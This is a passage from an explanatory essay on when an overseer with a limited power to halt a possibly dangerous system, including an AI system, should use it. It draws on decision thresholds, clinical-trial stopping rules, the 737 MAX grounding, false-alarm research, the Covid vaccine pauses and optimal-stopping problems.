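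The first of these decisions is very close. If the overseer waits when the probability of danger is 0.55, the expected harm in the next month is 2.7. There is a 40 percent chance of a second alarm without harm, after which the overseer would halt, and this adds 8.1. There is a 57 percent chance of a quiet month, which would lower the probability of danger to 0.37, where V is about 15.1, and this adds 8.6. The total expected loss is 19.4 from waiting and 20 from halting, so an overseer who halted after the first alarm would be making only a slight mistake.

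The decision is much clearer after two alarms. Even if the third month were quiet, the probability of danger would only fall from 0.78 to 0.62, still above the threshold. The overseer would halt whatever the next test found, so waiting for it would gain nothing, and the extra month of danger would bring the loss to 23.1.

From a starting point of 0.3, this policy has an expected loss of about 13, compared with 20 for halting today and 7.2 for waiting for a perfect test. It stops a dangerous system in time in about 79 percent of cases and needlessly halts a safe one in about 15 percent. A simpler policy, halting at the first alarm, has an expected loss of about 22, worse than halting today. A safe system sets off the alarm in one month out of five, so the simpler policy would eventually halt every safe system.

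This assumes that each month's test provides independent evidence. If the second alarm comes from the same faulty sensor as the first, or from a second team reading the same log, it adds no new information. The overseer's estimate then stays at about 0.54, and the overseer should keep waiting.

### What moves the threshold

With a useless test, one that raises the alarm equally often for safe and dangerous systems, the threshold would be 0.2, the same as for a decision to halt now or never. With a perfect test it would be 0.83. The quality of the evidence decides where the threshold falls between those two figures, and changing the other assumptions can move it outside them:

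| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.58 |
| The alarm probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.76 |
| The halt costs 40 | 0.79 |
| The halt costs 10 | 0.38 |
| The hazard rate is 20 percent a month | 0.31 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 0.10 |

Better evidence raises the threshold for halting because it is more worthwhile to wait for, but each result also changes the overseer's estimate of the danger more. If the probability of an alarm is 0.8 when there is danger and 0.1 when there isn't, a single alarm raises the overseer's probability of danger from 0.3 to about 0.77, which is just enough to justify halting.

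The loss from a halt includes any damage to the overseer's credibility, so an overseer whom nobody will believe after a false alarm should set that loss above 20 and wait for more evidence. A larger harm justifies halting on less evidence. If the harm is 1,000, the overseer's starting probability of 0.3 is three times the threshold, and the overseer should halt today, before any test.

### Stopping a clinical trial

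Medicine has the longest practical experience with stopping rules. In a large drug trial, a data monitoring committee independent of the doctors running the trial reviews the results while patients are still taking the drug. It can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. The committee faces the same problem as the overseer, because stopping ends the collection of evidence and few people will want to run the trial again.

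The more often researchers check a trial's results, the more likely they are to be misled by chance. They usually call a result significant if a useless drug would produce a difference that large no more than 5 percent of the time. If they check five times during the trial and stop at the first significant result, a useless drug will pass about 14 percent of the time. Group-sequential boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The best known, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is strictest at the start. With five equally spaced looks, the probability that a useless drug would produce a difference that large must be below about 0.000005 at the first look, 0.0013 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last.

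The overseer's thresholds follow the same pattern, starting high when many tests remain and falling to 0.2 when none are left. But O'Brien and Fleming wanted to limit false positives over the whole trial, while the overseer's thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Committees use their judgement to account for such harm. They treat the boundaries as guidance and commonly accept weaker evidence for stopping a drug that seems to be hurting people than for stopping one that seems to help.

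Trials that stop early for benefit tend to report very large benefits. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* cites an early review by Montori and colleagues of 143 such trials. On average, the trials had recruited 63 percent of their planned patients, and the median reported risk reduction was 47 percent. Trials with fewer events, such as deaths or heart attacks, reported larger effects.

Bassler and colleagues (2010) checked whether those effects were real by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had studied the same questions without stopping early. The relative risk, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, was 29 percent lower on average in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials found that a drug cut the risk by 20 percent, a trial that stopped early would typically have found a cut of about 43 percent. The gap was widest in trials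 with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

The cause is selection. Every trial's results vary by chance around the true effect, and a trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the drug look better than it is. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that researchers who take unplanned looks after very few events risk catching the data at a random extreme. How often drugs really work that well also matters. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, assuming that only 1 percent of drugs have an effect like that of the blood thinner warfarin. If such large effects are that rare, a spectacular early result is probably due in good part to luck.

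Statisticians, among them Steven Goodman and Donald Berry, objected to comparing trials that stopped early with trials that ran to their planned end. Completed trials never had a lucky enough streak to stop them, so they tend to slightly understate a drug's benefit, and the comparison exaggerates the bias in the trials that stopped early. Leaving out those trials would make a drug look worse than it is. The statisticians have a point about the size of the bias, but a doctor who reads only the trial that stopped early will still, on average, expect too much of the drug.

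An overseer can make the same mistake. One who halts after two alarms in two months has seen an alarm rate of 100 percent, although even a dangerous system raises the alarm only 60 percent of the time. Anyone who treats the observed rate as the true rate will overestimate how badly the system was behaving, and because the halt ends the tests, later quiet months can't correct the estimate. The posterior of 0.78 avoids this problem if the prior of 0.3 was fair, because it already allows for luck.

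### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was faulty, and the pilots could not counter the software. On November 7, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive that required airlines to remind their pilots how to recover. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

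The FAA then estimated how dangerous the aircraft was by multiplying three factors: how often a fault would occur, the chance that it would lead to an accident, and how deadly the accident would be. The December 3 analysis assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. It forecast 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, any figure above 0.02 requires the FAA to order some corrective action.

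The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, a job expected to take until July 2019. In written answers to the U.S. House, the agency said it had presented the analysis to a review board three times and that one of its managers and a Boeing engineer had signed a schedule for the fix on February 13. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft after the first crash before a second one crashed on March 10, 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. According to a U.S. House (2019) briefing paper, its pilots had cut off the motor that moved the tail, as the directive described.

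The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* accuses the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. It interprets the forecast of 15.4 fatal crashes as one every two years, a rate that would seem to justify grounding the aircraft but applies to a future fleet of 4,800. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the forecast would equal one crash for about every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. For the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, that means one crash in 24 years, or a chance of just under 3 percent in the eight months before the fix was due.

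At about 190 deaths per crash, a rough calculation puts the expected toll before the fix at about five. The limits in the FAA's handbook, which appear in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), allow up to three expected deaths while a repair is under way. By the FAA's own figures, then, it was somewhere near its usual practice and was not knowingly accepting a crash every two years.

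The problem was the assumption that only 1 in 100 crews would fail. If half would have failed, the same calculation gives 1.4 crashes before July. Nobody had good data on the failure rate. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had once arrived at 1 in 100 for a different analysis by asking several FAA pilots, getting wildly different answers, and choosing something in the middle. There was better evidence from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing ever told the FAA about this.

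The FAA's method also didn't show how much the result depended on that assumption. The National Academies found that the method compared a single best estimate with the guidelines and gave engineers no instructions on how to allow for uncertainty. An analyst who saw a 10 percent chance that half of all crews would fail would have expected about 0.16 crashes before July, nearly six times the FAA's figure, with almost all of that coming from the pessimistic case.

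The FAA also failed to get the analysis to the people who could act on it. Only the agency's head can ground an aircraft. Its chief of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee he was not familiar with the details of the December forecast, and the committee never learned which senior officials had seen it. In February Bahrami described the first crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". The engineers had done the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing must fix the software, so the FAA may never have separately considered whether the fleet should fly in the meantime.

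### Three days in March

The second crash should have changed the odds greatly. The chance of another MCAS crash between early December and March 10 was about 1 percent on the FAA's figures, but about 42 percent if half of all crews would fail. Someone who had thought that assumption only 10 percent likely would have raised its probability to about 80 percent after a second crash with the same cause. Even with a 50 percent chance that the two crashes were unrelated, the probability would have risen to nearly 50 percent.

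Other regulators grounded the aircraft before the United States did. China grounded it on March 11, the day after the crash. By the end of March 12, Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, Germany, France, Ireland and several others had followed. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify it. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of March 13, and the United States did at three that afternoon.

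Elwell was probably right that the foreign regulators had no better data. The FAA, which oversaw Boeing, knew more about MCAS than they did. They acted earlier because they were willing to ground the aircraft on the basis that the two crashes looked similar, while the FAA wanted to know the mechanism. Bahrami recalled that he was finally persuaded on March 13, when Boeing showed him the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft and told him that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up. MCAS works only with the flaps up. He went straight to Elwell and said they needed to ground the fleet.

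Some FAA engineers had wanted to move faster. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that, according to the transport department's inspector general, staff in the office that oversaw Boeing recommended a grounding because the crashes looked alike. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but managers never reviewed it because it lacked detailed flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* is more favorable to headquarters. It reports that the first raw data, which arrived on March 11, were hard to compare with the Lion Air records, and that early reports about how the aircraft had been set up suggested that MCAS might not be to blame.

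Those doubts were reasonable, but they don't justify the delay. The FAA could have lifted a grounding within days if the flight data had ruled out MCAS, and American airlines had only 74 of the aircraft. Because a grounding would disrupt so little and another crash could kill 150 or more people, the threshold for acting should have been low, and a probability of nearly one half was well above it. The FAA behaved as if it had a one-shot power and needed to be almost sure. No third aircraft crashed during those three days, but the delay after the first crash led to 157 deaths.

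The best defence of the FAA is that nobody could promise a short suspension. When regulators inspected the aircraft closely, they found other faults, including wiring that broke safety rules, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. An official who had foreseen twenty months on the ground might have wanted stronger evidence before grounding it. But most of those months were spent repairing real faults, so they are a poor measure of the harm a false alarm would have done.

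The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its usual process in March 2019 and that the process was out of date. The FAA accepted all seven recommendations listed by HSToday. The first was to write down how the agency decides whether to ground a fleet. The National Academies had advised against giving the FAA's engineers a numerical threshold for that decision.

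## What a false alarm costs the next warning

Suppose the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018 and the aircraft had turned out to be sound. The direct cost of the needless halt would have been the money airlines lost on idle planes. Boeing, the airlines and Congress would also have had a reason to doubt the FAA the next time it wanted to ground an aircraft. A false alarm can therefore cause further harm through lost credibility, if people respond less to a later warning.

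A rough estimate of the harm from lost credibility is the chance of another real danger, times the drop in compliance, times the harm that compliance would have prevented. If there is a 10 percent chance of a later danger that would do 100 units of harm, and a false alarm lowers the chance of compliance from 90 to 60 percent, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 units. If nobody would ever comply again, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 units, and the overseer has in effect used up the power, even though the law still grants it.

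A false alarm weakens the next warning less when the overseer can compel people to obey. An airline that distrusts the FAA still can't fly a grounded aircraft, but a family that distrusts a tornado siren can ignore it. An insider who warns about an employer can only try to persuade people.

Overestimating the credibility cost is dangerous too. Mackie's *'Deaf Ears'* (2016) describes how emergency agencies may delay a flood or fire warning, or play down the threat, because they worry that the public will tire of warnings. In the running example, an overseer who adds 20 to the cost of a halt for lost credibility would keep waiting after two alarms, when the original overseer would halt. If the credibility cost is really close to zero, waiting is a serious mistake.

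### Tornado warnings

The tendency to ignore warnings after false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are useful for studying it because false alarms are common and their rate differs from place to place. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes of similar strength in similar places from 1986 to 2004. They found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate, roughly the typical gap between a place and the average, went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter didn't conclude that forecasters should issue fewer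 warnings, because longer notice of a tornado prevented about as many deaths as false alarms added, so there was little to gain by trading one for the other.

Simmons and Sutter's finding is hard to explain if people don't know their local false-alarm rate, and surveys suggest they don't. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a county's actual rate did not predict what residents thought it was. Residents also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. People in counties with higher actual rates were still less likely to take shelter, which fits Simmons and Sutter's finding but doesn't explain it.

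Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern among 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and the actual local false-alarm rate predicted neither their beliefs nor whether they took shelter. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be harder to escape, for example at night, which could explain some of the extra deaths even if people still heeded warnings. The cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is therefore probably real in some places but smaller than it appears from the casualty figures.

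False alarms should also weaken the response to later warnings less for tornadoes than for most one-shot powers. Taking shelter takes a family perhaps half an hour, so it makes sense even if three in four warnings are false. A company that has to withdraw a product will tolerate far fewer false alarms.

### Warnings that give a probability

An experiment can rule out differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads unsalted brought a large penalty if they froze. Each participant saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt.

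Participants who received advice with more false alarms followed it less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

A likely reason is that a probability forecast allows for either outcome. A mild night contradicts a forecaster who said the roads would freeze, but not one who gave a 30 percent chance. Giving a probability would only partly help an overseer. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw many forecasts and could learn whether to trust them, while someone who issues one warning in a career has no track record. The halt is also all or nothing, whatever probability the overseer gives.

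### Two vaccine suspensions

Regulators halted two Covid-19 vaccines in spring 2021 because of blood clots. Many experts feared the halts would turn people against vaccination in general, and researchers were already running surveys that could show whether this happened.

Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine on March 11, and by March 16 most of the European Union had done the same. The evidence that it caused blood clots looked weak. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, knew of 30 people with clots among about 5 million who had received the vaccine, no more than it would expect without vaccination. The World Health Organization advised countries to keep using it.

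The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, published on March 18, 2021, describes 25 cases of rare clotting disorders linked to low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, among some 20 million vaccinated people. Nine of the patients had died. Among people under 50, doctors had reported 12 clots in the veins that drain the brain, compared with the 1.35 the agency expected. If that expected figure is right, the probability of at least 12 occurring by chance is less than one in ten million. The agency called a link possible but unproven, and concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

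Most countries resumed using the vaccine within days of the statement, but Denmark and Norway never did. From April, 12 of the 28 countries in a later comparison restricted the vaccine's use in younger people.

A month later, on April 13, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended that the United States pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which uses similar technology. Six women had developed the same kind of clot, after more than 6.8 million doses had been given. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, said the agencies were acting "out of an abundance of caution". They also wanted time to tell doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

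The pause lasted ten days. By April 21 the count had risen to 15 clotting cases, three of them fatal. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) estimated that using the vaccine for another six months at half the earlier rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid deaths and cause 26 clotting cases. The CDC's advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a warning about the risk to women under 50. In December it recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022, *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*).

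Scaled to ten days at the full earlier rate, those estimates suggest that the direct toll would have been roughly 60 to 160 deaths if everyone who missed an injection had stayed unvaccinated. Most of those people could soon get another vaccine, so the true number was probably far lower. A lasting loss of confidence among tens of millions of unvaccinated people could have led to many more deaths.

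### What happened to people's willingness

*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the change in vaccinations in 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with the change in 9 that did not. By early May, the pause had lowered the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine by an estimated half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

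Surveys taken closer to the event found larger effects. Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, analysed answers from 35,390 unvaccinated Europeans, recruited largely through Facebook. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 5 to 7 points more in countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine than in those that kept using it. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, found that willingness fell by 11 points in five suspending countries and hardly at all in three others. Part of the fall came before a country's own suspension, in response to news from abroad. But their baseline was a single day, March 10, with only about 70 answers per country.

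These results conflict less than they seem to. The surveys covered days or weeks, and the fall in willingness may not have lasted. Petersen and his colleagues saw some recovery in April, and *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found a 4-point rise in hesitancy that was mostly gone after a week. Vaccine was also scarce in Europe that spring, so when one person refused a dose, another could take it. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but their margin of error, judging from the significance test, was about six points either way, so they could have missed a fall as large as the one Agosti and colleagues found.

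How the suspension ended seems to have mattered. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the EMA's statement with people who answered just after it. Willingness to be vaccinated was almost 50 points higher in the second group. That estimate is based on 128 people and could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 83 points, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

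Because the American pause covered the whole country, researchers could only make before-and-after comparisons. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) summarises a survey of more than 18,750 people. The share in the two groups most willing to be vaccinated was 70 percent before the pause, 69 percent during it and 70 percent afterwards. When the researchers again questioned 1,143 unvaccinated people they had surveyed before the pause, attitudes had moved slightly in favour of vaccination.

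The pause hurt public acceptance of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine much more than acceptance of vaccination as a whole. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take that vaccine fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent by April 19.

### Does a visible pause build trust?

One of the Northwestern researchers, James Druckman, thought people had understood that science requires due diligence. On this view, a pause shows the public that somebody is checking and will act on what they find. Keeping quiet is also risky, because people may find out later. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35 percent said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and most of those felt that key information had been missing.

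The opposing view is that a halt confirms people's suspicions. When a regulator stops a vaccine and then calls it safe, the halt is more memorable than the reassurance.

Both can be right about different people. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) reports how Americans said the Johnson & Johnson pause had affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. Among those who trusted the CDC, 47 percent said their trust in the system had gone up and 13 percent said it had gone down. Among those who did not trust the CDC, 19 percent said it had gone up and 52 percent said it had gone down. Carrieri and colleagues found a similar split in Europe, where hesitancy rose among people with little trust in science and barely changed among the rest.

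An overseer should ask who will have to comply with the next warning. A well-explained pause may not hurt the overseer's credibility at all with a public that mostly trusts it, but even a reasonable false alarm may hurt it a lot with a company that already thinks the overseer is alarmist.

Salmon and colleagues' question about the monitoring system comes closest to measuring how willing people are to heed the regulator's next warning. The other vaccine studies measured confidence in vaccines, which isn't the same thing. Neither halt was a pure false alarm, because the clots were real. The studies mainly show that the public can forgive a short halt that ends with an explanation.

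### Justified precautions and mistakes

A halt can be the right decision even if the danger turns out not to exist. Under the best policy in the running example, about three in ten halts are unnecessary, so an overseer who never raised a false alarm would be waiting too long.

A halt is mistaken if the overseer should have rejected it on the evidence available at the time, because the danger was too unlikely to justify the harm of halting or because a milder step would have worked as well. By that test, the American pause looks justified, since the pattern of cases was unusual, doctors needed to know about heparin, and other vaccines were plentiful. The European suspensions are harder to defend, because vaccine was scarce and the first reports showed no excess of clots. The later discovery of a real risk doesn't prove they were justified, since a weak decision can also turn out well. Even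 then, the EMA saw no similar excess among older people, who had the most to gain from the vaccine. Restricting it by age, as many countries did in April, would have kept most of the benefit.

People often let the result of a decision affect how they judge its quality. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions, including one to perform a heart operation with an 8 percent risk of death. The students rated the same decision worse when they read that the patient had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

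Overseers who halt something face a harsher version of this bias. The public sees no disaster whether the halt prevented one or was a false alarm. The two vaccine investigations avoided this problem by finding cases that anyone could count. A halted AI system may leave no such evidence unless someone can safely keep testing it.

An overseer can at least publish the evidence behind a decision when making it, so that critics can judge more than the result. Vague wording defeats that purpose. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed two groups of unvaccinated Americans a CDC web page that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots and asked them to guess the number, which was six when the pause began. In the group chosen for its neutral or negative views of Covid vaccines, 69 percent guessed 100 or more, compared with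 47 percent in the other group.

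## Saving the power for a worse danger, or losing it while waiting

An overseer who uses a one-shot power to halt a real danger won't have it if a worse one comes later. The overseer can therefore have a reason to hold back even when the evidence is clear. But by the time a worse danger arrives, the power may have expired, or someone less willing to use it may be in charge.

### Which danger to stop

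Mathematicians have studied this choice as the Cayley-Moser problem. In 1875 Arthur Cayley worked out when someone buying lottery tickets should stop, according to *Knowing When to Stop* (2009), a popular history of such problems. Leo Moser simplified the problem in 1956 by replacing the tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. *Optimal Stopping*, a set of lecture slides from George Mason University, applies it to buying a house or looking for a job.

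An overseer faces dangers one at a time and can stop only one of them. Each danger has a severity between 0 and 1, and every severity is equally likely. The overseer can see how severe the present danger is but not how severe later ones will be, and has to stop it or let it through before the next one arrives.

We can solve this by again starting at the end. Let v(n) be the average severity of the danger the overseer stops when n dangers are still to come and the overseer chooses as well as possible. If only one is still to come, the overseer will stop it however severe it is, so v(1) is 0.5. If two are still to come, the overseer should stop the next one only if its severity is above 0.5, the average severity of the last danger. This happens half the time, and the dangers stopped then have an average severity of 0.75. The other half of the time, the overseer waits and stops the last danger,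 which averages 0.5. So v(2) is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The same reasoning works for any number of dangers. The next danger has a probability of v(n) of being milder than v(n), in which case the overseer keeps the power, which is worth v(n). Otherwise the overseer stops it, and its average severity is halfway between v(n) and 1. This gives

v(n+1) = v(n) × v(n) + (1 − v(n)) × (1 + v(n))/2 = (1 + v(n)²)/2

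| Dangers still to come after this one | Stop this one if its severity is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The overseer should be willing to use the power on milder dangers as the end approaches. With ten dangers still to come, the chance that at least one will be worse than 0.8 is 89 percent. With one to come, the chance is 20 percent, and an overseer who never uses the power prevents nothing. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) describes when the choice is made in a very long series. On average, the overseer uses the power a third of the way through, but one overseer in four still has it at the halfway point.

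This reason to wait is different from option value. In the Cayley-Moser problem, the overseer already knows exactly how bad the present danger is and waits only because a worse one may come. Most real overseers have both reasons to wait, but it helps to distinguish them because different facts remove or weaken them. After a conclusive test result, waiting has no more option value, but the overseer still has to decide whether to save the power for a worse danger. Having a second use of the power makes saving the first less important, even though it adds no evidence about the present danger. With nine dangers still to come, an overseer with two uses left should use one on any danger above 0.76, compared with 0.85 for an overseer with only one use left.

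In the running example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that another system will later threaten a harm of 300. Halting that system would save 280, after subtracting the loss of 20 from the halt itself, so an unused power is worth 0.1 × 280 = 28. Halting today's system would then lose 48 in total, 20 from the halt and 28 from using up the power, which is more than the expected harm of 30. An overseer whose only chance to halt today's system is now should therefore let it run.

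The model makes holding back look safer than it often is, because it treats each danger as a separate event that does its harm and ends, leaving the overseer free to deal with the next. But a large enough catastrophe would leave nothing to save the power for, and some small dangers are the early stages of large ones. If an overseer ignores a small outbreak to save the power for an epidemic, the outbreak may grow into one.

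### When one use makes the next one easier

People who discuss a pause in AI development sometimes say that the willingness to pause is limited, and that society should save it until AI systems can speed up safety research. A common objection is that society could pause more than once. The first pause could leave behind inspectors, procedures and legal authority, and it would show that a pause is possible. If researchers used the time well, the AI systems that followed might also be safer and more useful for the next pause.

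There is some historical support for the idea that an earlier stop can make a later one possible. A test-ban treaty followed the failed nuclear moratorium of 1958, and OpenAI held back a release within weeks of the American order against Anthropic's models. Neither case proves the idea. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, also came between the moratorium and the treaty, and may have helped bring the treaty about.

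If the objection is right, the later danger can lower the threshold for halting today in the running example instead of raising it. An overseer who has never halted anything might have a 50 percent chance of making the later halt work, and one with experience might have a 70 percent chance. Halting today then makes the later danger easier to stop, which is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 280 = 5.6. This reduces the net loss from halting today to 14.4 and lowers the threshold for a now-or-never choice from 0.2 to 0.14. When the power was single-use, the same later danger raised that threshold to 0.48.

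The usual reply is that a first use can also discourage a second, because people who give up a lot for a pause and get nothing useful from it will be less willing to try again. Supporters of a later pause say this would have happened if developers had stopped shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

Precedent matters most when the obstacle to a second use is inexperience or doubt that the power works. It can't restore a power that the law allows to be used only once. It does little for an employee who loses their job after speaking out, though it may help the next employee who wants to speak out. An overseer who hopes to set a precedent should be able to say what will still exist after the first use, such as a trained inspectorate or a tested procedure for restarting.

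### How an unused power disappears

Some powers have an end date written into the law or contract that creates them. Others pass to new people, as happened when most of the directors who had removed Sam Altman left OpenAI's board. A power can also become too harmful to use because many people now depend on the thing it would stop.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this last problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. That was a problem the commission could do something about,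 but it didn't foresee the much larger effects of a society organised around driving.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to keep technologies easy to change and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Earlier cases support him on the importance of alternatives. The United States could pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with little harm because it had plenty of doses of two others, and American airlines could manage without 74 aircraft. If that vaccine or those aircraft had been the only ones available, the same evidence would have been a weaker reason to stop using them.

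The running example can show how much a possible loss of power matters. Suppose again that a perfect test will give its result in a month, but that the overseer has a 10 percent chance of losing the power before then. If the system is dangerous, there is still a 5 percent chance that the harm comes first, which adds 5. Otherwise the overseer either still has the power and halts the system for 20, or has lost it and will eventually suffer the harm of 100. The expected cost of waiting with a dangerous system is

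5 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) = 31.6

and the threshold is 20/31.6 = 0.63, down from 0.83 when the power was secure.

| Chance of losing the power within the month | Probability of danger above which to halt now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

If the system is dangerous, losing the power is as bad as the harm arriving, because the overseer can no longer prevent the harm, so a fairly small risk of loss has a large effect. But an overseer who puts the probability of danger at 30 percent should still wait for the test unless the chance of losing the power is above 56 percent.

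Growing dependence lowers the threshold, as a risk of loss does. If the harm from a halt will rise from 20 to 28 during the month, the threshold is also 0.63. If it will rise to 60, the threshold is 0.32.

### Powers with an end date

A power that expires on a known date is like an ordinary financial option, which also has an expiry date. In the earlier investment example, an investor who could wait forever would start the project once it was worth twice its cost. If the opportunity ends in a year, the investor should start once the project is worth roughly 1.4 times its cost. On the last day, the investor should start if the project is worth more than it costs, because waiting is no longer possible.

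An overseer's threshold falls in the same way. With the imperfect monthly test described earlier, it is 0.58 if the tests can go on indefinitely, 0.32 if the power will outlast only one more test, and 0.20 on the last day. An overseer whose estimate stays at 0.3 should therefore wait at first and halt at the end. The reason to halt then is that no more tests are available to improve the estimate, not that the deadline is evidence of danger. An overseer whose estimate is 0.15 on the last day should let the power lapse.

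A distant end date makes no difference to an overseer who will have conclusive evidence well before it. As the date gets close, an extension can be very valuable, but it is worth nothing unless it allows time for a test. An overseer at 0.3 should be willing to give up as much as 12.8 for enough time to get the perfect test, because that is how much waiting for the test saves.

The risk of losing a power also weakens the case for saving it for a worse danger. *Full information problem with random horizon* (Entwistle and Sofronov, 2025) solves a version of the Cayley-Moser problem in which the series can end at any point without warning. If the series has a 5 percent chance of ending after each danger, the overseer should stop the first danger with a severity above 0.72. This threshold falls to 0.5 if the chance is 20 percent, and to 0.27 if it is 50 percent. Each threshold stays the same throughout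 the series because there is no fixed end date for the overseer to get closer to.

Keeping a power ready may also cost money. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, gives the solution for an endless series with a fixed cost for each new observation. If staying ready for each new danger costs 0.02 on the severity scale, the overseer should use the power on any danger above 0.8. If it costs 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.6.

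### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. The other parties needed a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, so the negotiators designed a "snapback" that nobody could block, as Just Security explains.

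The Council adopted it in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231*, 2015). Any country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. Vetoing that resolution could therefore only help to bring the sanctions back. The country that gave notice could call off the process during the thirty days if the problem had been resolved.

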